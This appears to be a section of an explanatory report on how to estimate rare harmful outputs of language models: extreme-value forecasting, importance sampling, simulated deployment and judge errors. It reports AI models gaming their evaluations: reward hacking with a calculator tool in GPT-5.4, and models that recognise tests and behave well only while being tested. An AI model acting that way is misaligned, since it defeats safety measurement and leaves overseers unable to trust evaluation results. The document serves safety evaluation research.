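All these calculations assume that results on different prompts are independent, given the model's harm rate. Benchmarks often break this assumption because their designers write many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean test weaker evidence.

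Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. The report does not give the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

When testers adapt each attempt to the results of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts they send. That trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign would then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the rates were 90% and 85%, it would divide the odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate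 against unsafe models, developers need to try the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost none report doing so.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A pass-or-fail grade throws away information. A model that refuses a request may have had a one-in-ten chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance, and both count as a pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. They call the chance that one query produces the unwanted behaviour in a single response its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

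1. Collect a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many responses or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*, the share of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
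5. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. The score there is ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the distribution of the sample maximum tends towards one of three shapes as the sample grows. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line in step 4 becomes straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel shape here, but the main support for it is that the forecasts often work.

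Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives the one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the transformed score. In this example, each increase shrinks the exponent of the probability by a third, from −6 to −4 to −2.67 and so on.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
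|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly show no failures, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to fail about once in every 15 attempts.

The risk of a severe failure can also add up across many queries, even if none is particularly dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level.

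### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the versions of those models from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

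The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. An overestimate is usually safer, since an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled full responses and checked them for a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

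The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test used. A developer who uses 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of a billion is extrapolating by a factor of a million, and has to assume the fitted line holds a thousand times further than the researchers checked.

### When the line breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight out to the scale of real use and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one query in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries would have about a 1% chance of including one, but ten billion real queries would include about 100. Without one in the test, the line would describe ordinary queries accurately but would not account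 for the dangerous ones.

The researchers found such errors with real queries too. They took toxic prompts from WildChat and calculated the chance that each response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Jones and colleagues had a better record with queries written by a language model, which were probably more alike than real users' queries.

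Schwarzer and Niekum also split the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually raises the forecast, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the line can raise or lower the forecast, and a kind of query missing from the test lowers it. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the method to err on the side of caution.

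Their remedy is to change the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, then trained the model to make the forecast from the test set match the results on the deployment set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, so nobody knows whether this would work on a leading commercial model.

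A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. When the researchers left out a safeguard and kept the same split throughout training, the forecast became much more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method blocks updates that improve the forecast by making the model riskier. They also recommend checking the trained model with measures not used in training, because it could learn to score well while failing in some other way.

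### Importance sampling

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring it takes many responses when failures are rare. If the true chance is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 responses has a 95% chance of containing no failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of responses needed by using importance sampling, a long-established statistical method. The method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference between that version and the original.

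Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the original model gives response *x* to a query, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the less safe version gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if a judge rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. After sampling *k* responses from the less safe version, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Each harmful response counts as less than one failure if the original model was less likely to give it. In this invented example, only two responses to a query are harmful.

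| | Chance in the original model | Chance in the less safe version | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response 1 | 0.009% | 15% | 0.0006 | 75 |
| Harmful response 2 | 0.001% | 5% | 0.0002 | 25 |

The weighted total is 75 × 0.0006 + 25 × 0.0002 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is the true rate. A typical estimate would be within about 10% of it.

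Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate real failure rates of this size with 500 samples, and that their method generally needs a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain sampling. They tested it on five models with downloadable weights, using 313 harmful requests. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 responses to each request from the original models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
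|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and the two models with scores of 1.6% look almost equally safe on a single response, but they differ greatly over 10,000 responses. Some of the failures in the last column may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 responses to 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything wrong.

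The chance of a harmful response also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request. In one case, Phi-4's chance of a harmful response was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds when other users phrase the same request differently.

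They then used estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst failures among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The experiment shows that the method can predict responses to new wordings of a familiar request, which is easier than predicting responses to new requests.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering. They suggest ways to extend the method to long tasks, where the worst incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 occurred, but haven't tried them.

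### Two later methods

Importance sampling can give inaccurate estimates if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model in the example also had a 0.01% chance of giving a third harmful response, which the less safe version gave only 0.001% of the time. The true failure rate would be 0.02%. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the third response would not appear and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the rest, it would appear with a weight of 10 and make the estimate about 100 times too high.

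Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the less safe version gradually. They adjust the model's weights to make the failure more common, while penalising large departures from the original model's behaviour. Their method doesn't need starting examples of the failure, but it does need a signal that points towards it. They studied events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in their most easily checked tests. The models were small, and these tests looked for particular pieces of text, because the researchers needed events whose true probability they could establish. Recognising a severe failure in a long response is harder than detecting such text.

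In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses with the original model, rather than a less safe version, and pause them at intervals. They drop some responses from crowded groups and copy those from sparse groups that look closer to failure, adjusting the weights to keep the total the same. On three types of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates differed from the reference rate by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell's method. However, the failures in this comparison were fairly common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of responses, and the researchers repeated each test only five times.

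The weighted method is also more accurate when evaluators change what counts as harmful after sampling. In a test with toxic stories, the researchers set up each method for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold so that milder stories also counted. When they reused the same samples, Angell's method underestimated the new rate by up to 58%, while the best versions of the weighted method were within about 3%. This is a good reason to prefer the weighted method for reporting both mild and severe rates from one set of samples.

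The best estimate also depends on how serious overestimates and underestimates would be. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on very small models and found that some often returned exactly zero. Their own method usually did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tended to overestimate could do better. For catastrophic harms, developers may reasonably prefer overestimates.

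### From frequent to rare, and from mild to severe

All these methods extrapolate from frequent to rare occurrences of the same failure. Evaluators first have to define the behaviour they are looking for, and every elicitation probability refers to that behaviour. If the behaviour is swearing, even a perfect forecast for a billion queries predicts only how likely the worst query is to make the model swear, not whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

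Extrapolating from mild to severe failures requires evidence that the two are related. The transformed score doesn't provide this, because a high score means a failure is likely, not severe. For the invented models A and B, the forecast for mild failures would favour B at any scale, even though B has five times as many severe failures.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of extreme behaviour by moving up a scale of severity in steps. For example, the method might select the longest 10% of a model's responses, generate more prompts like the ones that produced them, and repeat the selection on the new responses. After four such selections, it would have reached responses with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This works because a single quantity, response length, connects the mild cases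 to the extreme ones. Time to collision plays a similar role for cars, because a near-miss becomes a crash when it reaches zero, but no comparable quantity connects an insult to instructions for a nerve agent.

Evaluators can make a rare failure easier to count by telling the judge to flag borderline responses as well. Kaur points out that this raises the measured harm rate and can make it high enough to detect in a test of practical size. But it also changes what the test measures. If the judge counts vague descriptions of a weapon along with working instructions, most of the failures will be mild, and the evaluator is using a surrogate again.

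These methods are most useful when evaluators apply them to the severe failure itself. A developer worried about dangerous instructions can measure the chance that each query produces them, instead of inferring it from how often the model makes rude or silly mistakes. The result is still a rate of harmful text and doesn't measure how often that text leads to injuries.

### Changes in use

Each method also depends on the test queries resembling real ones. Kaur compared two common safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmarks' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. But when evaluators find no failures on one set of queries, they can't infer a limit on the failure rate for a different set unless they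 have some reason to connect the two.

OpenAI tested a more direct solution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next response. They used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, then compared the predictions with how often it did. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

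The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts in some categories. Where the rate of misbehaviour in those categories changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

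The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved a form of reward hacking with a calculator tool. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have thrown the predictions off by a factor of no more than about 2.5. Ordinary changes in use over a few months therefore seem manageable. But the study left out business customers and the coding agent Codex, and people who set out to misuse a model can change their approach after each release.

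The simulation can also miss very rare failures. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of responses (30 per million). Model B's severe failures would be just above that threshold, and model A's would be below it.

### Judges that make mistakes

A judge's false alarms matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in every 10,000 attempts, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. Among a million responses, the judge will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most 100 harmful ones, so the estimated rate will be about 11 times the true rate. Importance sampling doesn't fix this, because with enough samples it accurately estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, including the false alarms.

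People can check the flagged responses and remove the false alarms, but they can't easily find harmful responses that the judge passed. If the judge misses a fifth of failures at random, the estimate will be a fifth too low, which hardly matters on this scale. But if it misses every failure of one kind, such as subtly wrong drug doses, sampling more responses won't reveal the problem.

### Models that act differently when tested

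A model that recognises a test and behaves well throughout it undermines these methods more than a biased sample of queries does. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of doing this. It would then have at least a 50% chance of producing a clean result, so a clean result could at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe, however many prompts the test had. The sample-size formula does not account for this limit because it assumes that each additional prompt is a new chance to see a failure.

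Forecasting and importance sampling have the same weakness. If a model is much less likely to misbehave on a query that looks like a test, even a perfect estimate of the elicitation probability for that query will be low. The error comes from assuming that real queries would produce the same result.

Using real conversations makes tests harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in the simulated conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. But few ordinary conversations give a model a chance to do severe harm. The researchers still consider traditional stress tests crucial for the rarest risks, although models are most likely to recognise those tests.
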